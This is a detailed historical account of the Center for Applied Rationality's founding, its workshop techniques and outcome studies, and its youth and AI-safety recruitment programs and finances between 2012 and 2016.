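# The Center for Applied Rationality, 2012 to 2016

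## How rationality training left the Singularity Institute, 2011 to 2012

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking and deciding better, mostly in workshops of a few days. It grew out of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and took its present name in 2012. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety, and its supporters argued over whether it had ever been neutral about what its students did afterward. In its first years it could have been a general school of reasoning, a recruiter for work on AI risk, or both.

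### The institute and its blog

The Singularity Institute (SI or SIAI in documents of the time) took its name from the "singularity", the idea that machines smarter than people would change the world in unpredictable ways. Its staff thought such machines might destroy humanity, and classed this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its website now uses the new name even on documents from 2011 and 2012.

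For twelve years the Singularity Institute had worked largely on what its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called "movement-building". It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and used LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, to find supporters. The blog was based on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, according to RationalWiki's *LessWrong*. Its core texts were the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning.

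People on LessWrong distinguished epistemic rationality, which is skill at forming accurate beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is skill at reaching one's goals. CFAR often called instrumental rationality "competence". Its fundraising post *Why CFAR?* (2013) included following through on plans, pushing past fears and running a business under that term. A person can want to improve at either skill without caring about AI.

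The institute also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. In 2011 the institute's staff still called it "optimal philanthropy", and two of them, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were making the case to the movement's members for work on existential risk.

Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account of why the training began, from a January 2016 *New York Times* article on CFAR by the journalist Jennifer Kahn. According to Kahn, Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way to overcome this problem.

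Salamon gave a similar explanation in April 2011, in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), which announced the first camp. She wrote that the institute was paying for it because reducing existential risk took "more rational, effective people", who could train to do the research, fund it or use their influence. Both accounts start from AI, but Kahn presents the teaching as a remedy for bad thinking about it, while Salamon presents it as a way to supply the field with capable people. Hers is the better evidence for 2011, since she wrote it then and addressed it to the people she hoped would come.

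### Two camps in the summer of 2011

The institute held its first camp, a minicamp, in Berkeley from May 28 to June 4, 2011. Salamon chose that week because the place the institute had rented for a longer summer program came with a free week at the start. She taught the camp with Divia Melwani and Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer who had arrived as an intern that April and became the institute's executive director in November. The institute covered beds, meals and tuition, and asked newcomers to read at least twenty posts from the Sequences first. It received 112 applications for just over 20 places. The camp had existential risk in its title, but the plan also gave many hours to ordinary self-improvement, including five three-hour sessions on "social effectiveness" that covered topics such as body language and fashion sense.

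Salamon published the exit survey the following spring, in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). On a scale from zero to ten, participants gave a median of 10 for being glad they came, 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently, and 7 for whether their epistemic rationality had improved. They answered anonymously and were asked for accuracy over praise. But they were rating themselves at the end of an intense week, with no comparison group, and one LessWrong reader pointed out that such judgments are least reliable close to the event. After another reader asked where the negative comments were, an organizer posted the participants' collected complaints.

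One man who had attended described benefits nearly a year later that had little to do with AI. He wrote that he dressed better, felt more relaxed around strangers and made better decisions in his job at Valve Software, a video game company. He had also used the camp's techniques to change his feelings about having children.

The Rationality Boot Camp followed, from June into August. In *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), the organizer, who posted on LessWrong as Jasen, had announced ten weeks of training, six days a week. Participants would learn to bet at the right odds, meditate and draw. They would also practice Rejection Therapy, making requests they expected others to refuse. Jasen compared the program to what universities would offer if they really wanted to teach thinking, and did not mention AI risk. Jasen also promised A/B tests, in which participants would try different exercises so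 that the organizers could compare the results.

One reader calculated that ten weeks on an army schedule came to 660 hours and advised the organizers to try a single week first. Others asked whether participants could refuse an exercise, and a few disliked the name because it reminded them of military indoctrination.

John Faben, a participant who had read all of LessWrong, kept a diary of the opening days, *The first four days* (2011). He thought a session on "non-violent communication", a method for talking without moral judgment, included strong claims with little evidence. For Rejection Therapy he asked several people to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three ice cream shops to ask for free ice cream. He had fun but doubted that the exercise was useful. Salamon ran a trivia game in which everyone guessed privately, shared their guesses and reasons, then guessed again, to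 feel what changing one's mind is like. Faben thought he had moved too little toward the others' answers, but he could not be sure because the group kept no proper records, although the camp had promised A/B tests. He did find one exercise illuminating, in which participants gave their actual reasons for a belief instead of justifications for it.

He concluded that he would enjoy the camp but might not learn much from the lessons. Three days of classes out of ten weeks are too few to show whether he was right. Salamon replied under the post that he might get more from the exercises if he tried them before judging them. She added that the institute was running the camp "mostly to learn how to run such programs".

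### Paying participants in 2012

Over the winter, Salamon and Yudkowsky turned to developing lessons. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) describes their team testing drafts on small groups every week and revising them. It also describes a finished sample lesson on sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which should not affect what one does next).

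On March 29 the team asked LessWrong for help, offering prizes for exercises that would train particular thinking skills. Rice and Naik record several requests and winners. One of Yudkowsky's posts was about checking whether a decision rests on its consequences. Another post in the series was about being specific, and Faben had found the Boot Camp's exercise for that skill unsatisfying.

The same day, Salamon announced three more minicamps: May 11 to 13, June 22 to 24 and July 21 to 28. Their title no longer mentioned existential risk. Participants now paid $650 for a three-day camp or $1,500 for the July camp, with some scholarships available. They would practice rough numerical estimation and using Bayes' theorem (a rule for revising a probability given new evidence) in daily life. They could also book individual meetings about their careers. Talking to the Singularity Institute about philanthropy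 was "entirely optional", as was advice on working to reduce existential risk.

Some readers were still wary. One wanted a cost breakdown as proof that the camps were not an institute fundraiser, and another thought the post read like a run-of-the-mill self-help scam. An organizer replied that lodging and meals cost about $115 per person per night. The three-day camps took four nights, so this came to $460 of each $650 fee. About five people also worked full-time for over a month before each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month. On these numbers the camps lost money, so they were not a fundraiser. The loss is little evidence against recruitment as a motive, since an organization that wants recruits may be willing to subsidize them.

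Salamon more or less accepted the self-help charge. She wrote that the workshop format was standard but the content was different, covering Bayesian mathematics, microeconomics and the science of human error. The organizers also used the 2012 minicamps to run a small randomized trial. In July, Muehlhauser called the new retreats "extremely well-reviewed" but gave no scores.

### From the Feynman Foundation to CFAR

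Rice and Naik date the Center for Applied Rationality's articles of incorporation to July 18, 2011, in the middle of the Boot Camp, when the founders still called the organization the Feynman Foundation. A month later, the Singularity Institute published a strategic plan that included encouraging a new organization to take over rationality teaching.

The project's working name changed quickly. Staff called it "Rationality Org" in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) and "Rationality Group" by February. Salamon used the initials CMR in her minicamp post in March. The final name appeared in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) on May 8, 2012, three days before the first of that year's minicamps. On July 10 the founders amended the articles to change the legal name from the Feynman Foundation to the Center for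 Applied Rationality.

This is why accounts disagree about when CFAR was founded. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, and CFAR's federal tax return, *Form 990* (2022), both give 2011 as the year of formation, which fits when the corporation was formed. CFAR's *Official Records* page says "Founded in 2012", which fits when the organization took its name and held its first camps under it. Andrew Critch writes on his web page, *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, that he cofounded it "between 2011 and 2012".

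The date of its tax exemption is less clear. Rice and Naik write that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approved the Feynman Foundation as a charity on July 26, 2011, only eight days after the date of the articles. But on July 16, 2012, Muehlhauser wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) that CFAR had "recently" received approval. The IRS usually takes months to decide such applications, and it can backdate an exemption to the day a charity was formed. Most likely, the IRS approved the application in 2012 and made the exemption effective from July 2011.

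### The founders

The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names four founders: Salamon, Critch, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, who appears in the 2012 documents as Michael Smith. All four taught at that year's minicamps.

Salamon had worked at the institute for three years and had experience from the 2011 camps. She and Yudkowsky led the planning. Galef came from outside the institute. She had studied statistics at Columbia University, worked as a freelance journalist and, since 2010, co-hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking*. She was CFAR's president until 2016. Smith had a doctorate in mathematics education, and CFAR's tax returns from 2013 list him as chief financial officer. Critch had a doctorate and had done research in computer science and applied mathematics. He defined rationality as "reasoning and acting effectively to achieve goals" and saw it as a tool for effective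 altruism.

A commenter on *Why CFAR?* complained in 2013 that CFAR's staff had no record of the successes it proposed to teach. He would have preferred accomplished scientists or entrepreneurs. Another reader answered that nobody could have a track record in a subject CFAR was still inventing.

Yudkowsky is not listed as a founder, although he helped plan the organization, wrote for the exercise prize and taught at the minicamps. Muehlhauser wanted him to return to work on the theory of "Friendly AI" (AI that would be safe and good for humanity).

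### Reasons for the split, and what stayed shared

The institute said it was separating out rationality training because teaching rationality and researching AI risk in one organization caused "branding confusion", and a separate organization would let it concentrate on research. Muehlhauser wrote in July 2012 that its donors were anxious to see it move from movement-building to Friendly AI, and that he had been fighting for that since his appointment. A reader of the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) had asked why the institute was keeping the Singularity Summit, given this reasoning. By December 2012 it had transferred the Summit to Singularity University.

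The institute still expected to benefit from rationality training after the separation. In the report for December 2011, its staff predicted that the new organization would raise general standards of thinking and also "bring significant funding toward existential risk reduction". One goal of the strategic plan was to improve critical thinking in the wider world, because the institute needed more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". Participants at the 2012 camps could ignore AI, but the institute, which had launched the camps, was counting on some of them to take an interest in it.

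Under this arrangement, CFAR started with its own name and, according to Muehlhauser, sound organizational tools. He thought the institute had fallen behind its own plans largely because it had "poured so much into launching CFAR", though he considered the launch perhaps its most impressive work of the year.

The two organizations kept sharing people and donors. In July 2012 Salamon was still building a model of AI risk for the institute, and several of its staff were helping to prepare SPARC, a free summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. Supporters could earmark gifts to the institute's July fundraiser for CFAR, and the matching money would also go to CFAR. Jesse Liptrap, a longtime donor who became the institute's treasurer in December 2011, is listed as treasurer in CFAR's 2014 tax return.

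The accounts for 2012 suggest that CFAR still depended heavily on the Singularity Institute. According to the filings in ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, CFAR began the year with $250, took in $90,493 and spent $3,219, which would barely have paid one staff member for a month. If two dozen people had paid full price at each of the three minicamps, they would have brought in about $67,000, but CFAR recorded only $20,000 in program fees. Scholarships may explain part of the gap, but the institute was renting the lodgings, and it almost certainly collected most of the fees and paid most of the bills.

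## What the workshops taught and whether they worked

After the 2012 minicamps, CFAR settled on a standard format called the mainline workshop, which consisted of about four days of classes for people new to its material. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists seven of these workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. The full price was $3,900, far more than any of the minicamps cost. Students and others could get financial aid, and people who later decided the workshop was not worth it could ask for a refund.

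### Four days in a rented house

In *The Happiness Code*, Kahn (2016) described a workshop she attended in San Leandro, near San Francisco, in the summer of 2015. Thirty-six participants, six staff members and six volunteers slept in one house, some on mattresses on the floor. Most participants were programmers in their twenties. As far as she could tell, nobody left the house for four days, even for coffee, and every class ended with the group chanting "3-2-1 Victory!"

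Applicants first had an interview with an instructor and filled in a long questionnaire about their traits and habits. A friend or relative filled in a similar one. Salamon told Kahn that a fair number of people applied because they wanted to fix their irrational colleagues, and that CFAR was not looking for such applicants.

In one class, "comfort-zone expansion", participants did something that made them uncomfortable and watched what happened. One man sang, another took off his shirt, and a third put his hand into a pan of leftover curry and found that he enjoyed it. The exercise resembled the Boot Camp's Rejection Therapy but was looser.

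CFAR kept in touch with participants after the workshops. By 2015 it was emailing them exercises, holding online hangouts and training alumni to have follow-up conversations with newer participants. Alumni also had a mailing list, a weekly "rationality dojo" at the Berkeley office and a yearly reunion, which about 130 people attended in 2015.

### Three aims and four techniques

In 2013, CFAR planned to build a community of people with three qualities: competence, epistemic rationality and "do-gooding", meaning they cared about improving the world and worked at it. Including do-gooding moved CFAR closer to effective altruism, though the plan did not name a cause.

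Much of the teaching was about getting oneself to act. CFAR taught if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, under the name "trigger-action plans". A person picks a specific event that will happen anyway and attaches a small action to it, as in "When I put my key in the door after work, I will change into my running shoes." They then rehearse the sequence in their head a few times. The event is meant to prompt the action, so the person does not have to remember it or decide again when tired.

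Goal factoring is a technique for deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing in its present form. At Kahn's workshop, Valentine Smith asked participants to choose a goal and list everything they expected to get from achieving it. They then looked for other ways to get each item. Someone who wants a promotion for the money could ask for a raise or change jobs. Finally, they imagined having every item on the list. Anyone who still felt dissatisfied had probably left out a motive, perhaps an embarrassing one such as impressing a former girlfriend.

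Julia Galef told Kahn that the method drew on behavioral economics and on research into the "introspection illusion", people's mistaken belief that they know their own motives. Kahn thought the exercise was ordinary introspection done very carefully, but the participants loved it. A variant, aversion factoring, starts from a task that someone keeps avoiding. A software developer named Andrew had assumed he put off applying for jobs because he feared rejection. When he imagined applying with no chance of rejection, he still did not want to apply, and he concluded he was afraid of choosing the wrong career.

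A third technique, which CFAR called "Murphyjitsu", is a way to fix plans before they fail. Suppose someone intends to finish an application by Friday. They imagine that it is now Saturday and the application is not done, and notice whether this surprises them. If it does not, they ask what most likely went wrong. Perhaps a referee never replied, so they change the plan and phone the referee today. They repeat the exercise until failure would shock them. It resembles the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and works out why. CFAR added the test of surprise because its staff thought that people's gut expectations, which they called the "inner simulator", often contained information that their plans left out.

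Double Crux is a technique for two people who disagree. Each person looks for their cruxes, which are beliefs that, if changed, would change their mind about the original question. A double crux is a belief they disagree about that is a crux for both of them. In an ordinary argument, by contrast, many of the points each person lists are not the reasons they hold their view.

Suppose two parents disagree about whether their ten-year-old should walk to school alone. The mother says it would teach independence, and the father says it is dangerous. The father already agrees that independence is good, so more arguments for it will not move him. When he asks himself what would change his mind, he finds that nearly all his worry is about one busy road. If he were sure the child could cross it safely, he would say yes. The mother finds that she would say no if the child could not. They could investigate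 this question together by agreeing on what would count as safe, then following the child at a distance for a week and watching every crossing.

The father might instead discover that he would still say no if the road were safe. Then the road was not his crux, and he has to keep looking. If someone holds a view for several reasons, none of them decisive, there may be no single crux to find. CFAR also taught "anti-crux", in which the two people list what they will both still believe no matter who turns out to be right. This can keep a disagreement from seeming larger than it is.

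### From separate techniques to one skill

Until 2015 the workshops consisted mainly of separate techniques. In its review that December, CFAR compared this to teaching people to sound out words one letter at a time. Running the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had pushed the staff to work out what the techniques had in common, and they now believed that a single skill could strengthen all three of CFAR's aims, an idea they called "one pillar, not three". They moved the techniques into the first two days and used the second half of the workshop for combining and applying them.

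Under the new approach, CFAR treated competence as a kind of epistemic rationality. Someone who is often late and does not want to be may have a wrong belief about how long things take, or part of them may not believe that being late does any harm. They can use Double Crux on the conflicting views in their own head, which CFAR called "internal double crux", until they reach a more accurate view and start arriving on time.

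CFAR thought the same method could help people do good. Someone might notice that part of them thinks the world matters while another part is afraid to look at its problems, and let the two parts exchange information. The staff wrote that this did not change anyone's goals, and admitted that their evidence was informal and anecdotal. The method was delicate to teach for an organization that wanted more people working on existential risk, because helping people discover that they already care about the world's problems can be hard to tell apart from persuading them to care.

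### The 2012 trial

For the trial at the 2012 minicamps, CFAR randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants and used the other 17 as controls. Both groups took surveys beforehand and about a year later, and their friends filled in surveys about them. CFAR also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and scored the answers for epistemic rationality, but it dropped this measure because the scores were unreliable.

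In its December 2013 fundraising post, CFAR reported that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year. It found gains on short measures of emotional stability and of general self-efficacy, people's belief that they can solve their problems.

Both results are weak evidence. With groups this small, a simple comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least around one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile. A four-day workshop could do a lot of good and still have a smaller effect than that. The gains are also doubtful because the trial measured many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by chance, as CFAR's research associate Dan Keys later acknowledged in *2015 Longitudinal Study*. CFAR told one LessWrong reader that it had expected to learn little and had run the trial to find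 out which hypotheses to test next.

CFAR was slow to publish even that much. In the 2013 post, it promised details "soon", including many more negative results. About a year later, a reader noticed that CFAR's website still described it as breaking new ground with randomized trials, and CFAR conceded that it should not be making the claim. Two years after promising the details, it still had not posted them. When Keys's new study came out, someone who had been in the control group wrote that this was disappointing and "makes me trust this round of data less". Keys agreed. He explained that CFAR had not written up the trial because it was too small to be informative, and said "that decision was a mistake". He promised to post the numbers. At that point, CFAR had published only a few sentences of results, with no full table of outcomes and nothing from the friends' surveys.

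### The 2015 longitudinal study

For the new study, Keys surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a year later 135 of them took the survey again. The study had no control group, because CFAR thought it would be too expensive to find people who wanted to come and randomly choose some to keep away for a year. Nearly all the measures were self-ratings. The participants attended before the Summer Fellows Program, so the results are mostly about the older curriculum of separate techniques.

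Keys reported each change as an effect size, *d*. This is the average score after the workshop minus the average before it, divided by the standard deviation of the earlier scores. A *d* of 0.45 means the average participant ended up where someone at the 67th percentile had been at the start.

The last column of the table shows what each effect would be if the 61 people who did not answer the second survey had not changed at all, a pessimistic assumption that Keys raised. Since 69 percent did answer, every effect shrinks to 69 percent of its size.

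| What Keys measured | *d* | *d* if non-respondents did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| How often people found a useful new technique | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Happiness | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Income (not significant) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
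| Hours worked (not significant) | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Participants also felt less stuck in life (0.31), and self-efficacy and emotional stability rose again, by 0.16 and 0.13. The 2012 trial had almost no chance of detecting effects of that size, so its positive results were either luck or overestimates. Participants were no more likely than before to talk with others about their biases, faults or strategies.

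Epistemic rationality was one of CFAR's three aims, but the study provided very little evidence about it. Keys included tests of four reasoning errors. To keep participants from learning the answers, he gave each question to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterward, which left small groups. On three of the tests he could not detect the error, so he could not measure any improvement. The fourth was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent afterward, a difference that could easily be chance.

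### How well the results hold up

Keys discussed the weaknesses of his study at length, including its reliance on self-report. The workshops taught people that they should plan for obstacles and that emotions should help them, so participants may have learned which answers sounded good. He advised putting less weight on the results for obstacles and emotions, which include the two largest effects in the study. The question about obstacles was part of the measure of project habits, and it rose more than any other item in that measure (0.48). The results for work satisfaction and conscientiousness are smaller but easier to believe. Keys was also surveying two friends of each participant, which would have been a better check, but he was still collecting their answers when he published.

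His argument about the missing respondents is fairly good. He reasoned that people who answered late, after several reminders, probably resembled those who never answered. The first tenth to reply had improved far more than the others on an index of the twelve main measures, but among the rest, later respondents had improved almost as much as earlier ones. Extending this trend to include the people who never answered lowered the average only from 0.54 to 0.51. For the two latest workshops, he followed up until 88 percent had answered, and their average was also 0.54. The real loss is probably smaller than the one assumed in the table's last column.

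Regression to the mean is a harder problem. People may sign up for a workshop when life is going badly, and they would probably feel better a year later even without it. Keys pointed out that many had signed up months in advance, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked five colleagues to rate whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers ranged from −4 to +3 and averaged 0.4. These were guesses by people who had mostly met the participants at the workshop itself, and they disagreed about the direction.

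Keys had a better argument against the idea that participants were steadily improving anyway. Some took the second survey after about six months and others after more than a year, and those who waited longer had not improved more. Conscientiousness also normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at their age. But participants recovering from a bad period might be back to normal within six months, in which case both groups would show the same improvement. Only a comparison group could settle this, and a LessWrong reader suggested using people who had wanted to attend but could not make the dates. Keys answered that there were too few of them, and that CFAR had considered surveying other LessWrong readers or its newsletter subscribers but decided against it.

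Participants probably became somewhat better organized and happier with their work. The workshop probably contributed to this, though it is unclear how much. CFAR had not shown that participants reasoned better.

### What alumni said

Ben Kuhn, who ran Harvard's effective altruism group, gave a similar account a little over a year after attending the May 2013 workshop. He had stopped forgetting appointments and leaving important tasks to the last minute. He slept more, after noticing that he lost more time the next day than he gained by staying up late. He had quit a choir and held singing parties instead, which gave him the part he enjoyed without the rehearsals. He had found a job and several speakers for his group through the alumni network.

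But he had rarely used some of the explicit techniques and found the lessons on Bayes' theorem "pretty unhelpful". He did not think he had become much better at reasoning, and he wondered how much would have changed if he had simply flown to California to spend a few days with similar people.

Kahn made one useful discovery during an exercise, which was that she had been putting off seeing a financial planner because she was afraid of being told to spend less. Other participants had larger ambitions. One told her that self-help was "just the gateway" and that the real goal was to "save the world."

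### Salamon's later view

In *Comment reply*, a post she called guesswork, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had not got further toward an art of rationality that helped people with hard problems such as AI risk. Her main explanation was that CFAR had mostly kept or dropped classes based on whether staff found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed changed by them. It had not checked enough whether a class helped anyone make progress on a problem outside the workshop. Such checks are slow and often disappointing, so instructors drifted toward work that didn't involve them.

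She had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the teaching honest. But it could take years to learn whether a technique had helped with AI safety, while she could see at once whether it made people more interested in AI careers or more impressed by CFAR. She believed she had tried to improve people's thinking rather than persuade them, but that the quicker signals had still influenced which techniques she chose.

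Her example was internal double crux, which she developed partly from the way mathematicians question a proof until they can see why it must be true. She then led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She featured it prominently in the Summer Fellows Program and in later workshops for computer scientists, largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. In hindsight she thought it often helped people talk themselves into things. One man, badly burnt out from AI safety work, used it with her to settle his doubts, went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later.

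Salamon's account is the most direct evidence that recruitment affected what CFAR taught, and she was the person best placed to know. But she was recalling events from years earlier, and her clearest examples come from programs about AI rather than mainline workshops. In the comments, she still listed goal factoring, Double Crux and the inner simulator among CFAR's successes, along with the friendships people made.

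She went further in CFAR's fundraising post of December 2025, after it had started holding workshops again. She wrote that about 1,900 people had attended its longer programs, and that many had made friends or reconsidered their careers there. But she could no longer bring herself to run the old workshops. She said she had been frightened about AI the whole time, and had paid most attention to participants who might work on AI safety, give money or spread the group's ideas. She also thought the staff had presented themselves as knowing more than they did. She noted that most of the material had still not been tested in a randomized trial.

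Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, had made a harsher criticism in a comment on CFAR's announcement of the new workshops. He wrote that some staff had pursued their own agendas, often without telling participants, and had sometimes put those agendas ahead of participants' interests. He declined to give details, which makes the charge hard to assess, and said this had not seemed to be a problem for at least 95 percent of participants.

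## SPARC, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and how CFAR was paid for

Besides its workshops for paying adults, CFAR ran two free summer programs for people it had selected. SPARC was for teenagers who were very good at mathematics, and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program was for people who might do research on AI safety. Sponsors covered the costs of both. CFAR paid for everything else with workshop fees and donations until 2016, when it received a grant of about a million dollars.

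### SPARC

The first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition began nine days after the last of the 2012 minicamps. It ran at the University of California, Berkeley, from August 6 to 13, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and was open to high school students of any year. From 2013 to 2017 the camp lasted nearly two weeks each August. In 2014 it had almost twice as many students as the year before, and by the end of that year 90 people had attended.

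Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, looked into SPARC before funding it in May 2016. It found that many of the students had ranked near the top of the American entrants in national or international mathematics competitions. The organizers included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford; Yan Zhang, a visiting mathematics professor at Berkeley; Andrew Critch, by then a research fellow at MIRI; and Anna Salamon. All of them except Salamon were volunteers.

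In 2015 the organizers applied for money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They proposed to teach AI, "cognitive debiasing" (noticing and correcting errors in one's reasoning) and how to choose a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research as "a primary consideration" in the career advice. Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society. FLI gave them a three-year grant, which provided about $30,000 a year in 2016 and 2017. The organizers had good reason to emphasize AI to this funder, so the proposal is only a rough guide to what the students learned.

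SPARC cost CFAR little. In 2014, Dropbox, the search company Quixey and MIRI covered its $62,000 in expenses other than staff time. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) listed the sponsorship among the year's achievements. For 2015, CFAR named Cisco and MIRI as the sponsors.

SPARC's accounts for that year show spending of $90,942, including $53,014 for facilities and $12,000 for CFAR salaries. The total was $11,592 over budget, and CFAR paid the difference. In December, CFAR told its donors that SPARC had cost it nothing except staff time. Both statements can be true, because the overrun was slightly smaller than the salaries, so the sponsors' money was enough to cover everything else.

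Open Philanthropy granted SPARC $304,000 over two years. The camp's 2016 budget was $167,000, over 50% more than it had spent the year before, mainly because it wanted to fund half of a full-time logistics manager's position. FLI was paying $29,350 of this, and Open Philanthropy gave $137,000, nearly all the rest. Open Philanthropy thought the camp was too new, and the students too young, for anyone to measure its impact. It based its decision on its high opinion of the instructors and the students' talent. It was especially interested in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism and of risks from AI.

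Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $120,000 for EuroSPARC, a European pilot planned for that summer. The budget covered roughly 20 students and 10 instructors for eight days, or about $6,000 per student. Students would attend for free, and the instructors, unlike most of SPARC's, would receive some pay. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy gave another $340,000 for the camp, by then called the European Summer Program on Rationality.

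In its December 2015 review, CFAR told donors that it might hold camps to find especially talented high school students "for training and recruitment into existential risk research". CFAR was suggesting a future program, not describing SPARC.

### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was openly meant to find researchers. MIRI hired CFAR to identify people with mathematical talent and develop their ability to work on AI safety. The program ran from July 7 to 26, 2015. Participants attended free. MIRI covered the running costs and also paid CFAR $85,000 to develop and teach the curriculum.

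CFAR announced the program only ten weeks before it began, and planned to run it only if it could find at least 14 good participants. The organizers admitted that it was a last-minute idea, and thought attitudes to AI risk had changed so much that they could not have planned such a program a year earlier. To prepare, CFAR held two short workshops for alumni on applying the style of thinking in the Sequences, one to daily life and hard problems such as existential risk, and the other to AI risk in particular.

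To make room for the Summer Fellows Program, CFAR mostly dropped the goals it had announced for 2015. It had started the year wanting to build a "minimum strategic product", a program that could sometimes make people capable of working on an important problem that was short of skilled workers. The first two goals were to create a measure of participants' "strategic usefulness" and to start tracking it. CFAR did both, then found the measure too unwieldy and awkward to use regularly on participants. It thought it had probably met the third goal, and did not check the fourth and fifth. The staff considered this acceptable because the goals were meant to test whether CFAR could "train people who matter for the world", and the Summer Fellows Program seemed to be a better test.

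One LessWrong reader found this alarming, because an organization that was doing badly by its own measure and wanted to hide it would also stop using the measure. To the reader, this and the new emphasis on sending people to MIRI made CFAR look a little too much like a "cult recruitment vehicle". CFAR agreed that its original wording was bad and rewrote the passage, but the new version still gave no scores, so readers could not tell whether the suspicion was right.

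Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the program "a resounding success". He wrote that many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research (work on making advanced AI pursue what people want) and that the program had led directly to several MIRI hires. One participant thought this was too strong and was unsure whether anyone had gained new skills. This participant thought that people had learned about new ideas, been persuaded of various positions and made friends, and that this was enough to explain the hires.

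Soares replied that he was not claiming that even the typical participant had improved. He said at least one of the people MIRI hired would not have joined without the program, and that this alone was a very good result for three weeks. A mathematician commenting on the same post counted two excellent new researchers for MIRI, and several others he would have liked it to hire if it had more money and staff. He said AI companies trying to set up safety teams had told him they could not find suitable people.

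Soares and the participant were mostly talking about different things. The program could recruit a few researchers without making anyone better at research, and the evidence that it led to hires is much stronger than the evidence that it improved skills. The participant's remark about being won over also fits Salamon's later account of how she used internal double crux at the program. MIRI was pleased enough to keep the program going, and MIRI (2019) announced the fifth annual one.

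### A workshop for AI students

On July 1, 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a separate grant of $111,757 for CFAR to hold a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". According to the project summary in FLI's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community*, the workshop was needed because researchers must think carefully about the risks of AI, but even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to affect their judgment on this subject.

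The workshop was almost certainly a different event from the Summer Fellows Program, though Rice and Naik were unsure. FLI paid the grant on September 1, after the program had ended, and in December CFAR listed the workshop among its plans for 2016, alongside a second Summer Fellows Program. Rice and Naik's timeline has no entry for such a workshop in 2016, so it is unclear what came of the grant.

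Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, had written in an email that four of the five founders were CFAR alumni and that CFAR had been "instrumental" in creating FLI. Salamon posted his words in January 2015 under her appeal to donors, *CFAR fundraiser far from filled 4 days remaining* (2015). FLI is one of the best examples of CFAR's influence on AI safety, although the evidence comes largely from people who liked CFAR and were funding it within months.

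### What the workshops earned

At the end of 2013 CFAR was $30,000 in the red and had borrowed money to pay its staff. In 2014 its nine mainline workshops took in about $435,000. Venues, food and other non-staff costs came to $210,000, which left a surplus of $225,000. But basic operations cost about $42,000 a month, or $504,000 over the year. The surplus covered a little under half of that, and donors had to provide most of the rest.

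In 2015 CFAR held fewer than half as many workshops, partly to make time for other programs. Each workshop earned more, but their total earnings fell by almost half.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline workshops | 9 | 4 |
| Workshop surplus before staff costs | $225,000 | $123,000 |
| Average surplus per workshop | $25,000 | $31,000 |
| MIRI's fee for the Summer Fellows Program | none | $85,000 |
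| Basic operations for the year | $504,000 | $480,000 |
| Share of operations covered by surplus and fee | 45% | 43% |

MIRI's fee was worth almost as much to CFAR as three workshops. Without it, the workshop surplus would have covered only about a quarter of basic operations, although the staff could have used some of the freed time to run more workshops. CFAR's other events brought in little or nothing. The 2015 alumni reunion cost it about $15,000 after donations, and a training session for an unnamed company broke even.

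### The winter fundraisers

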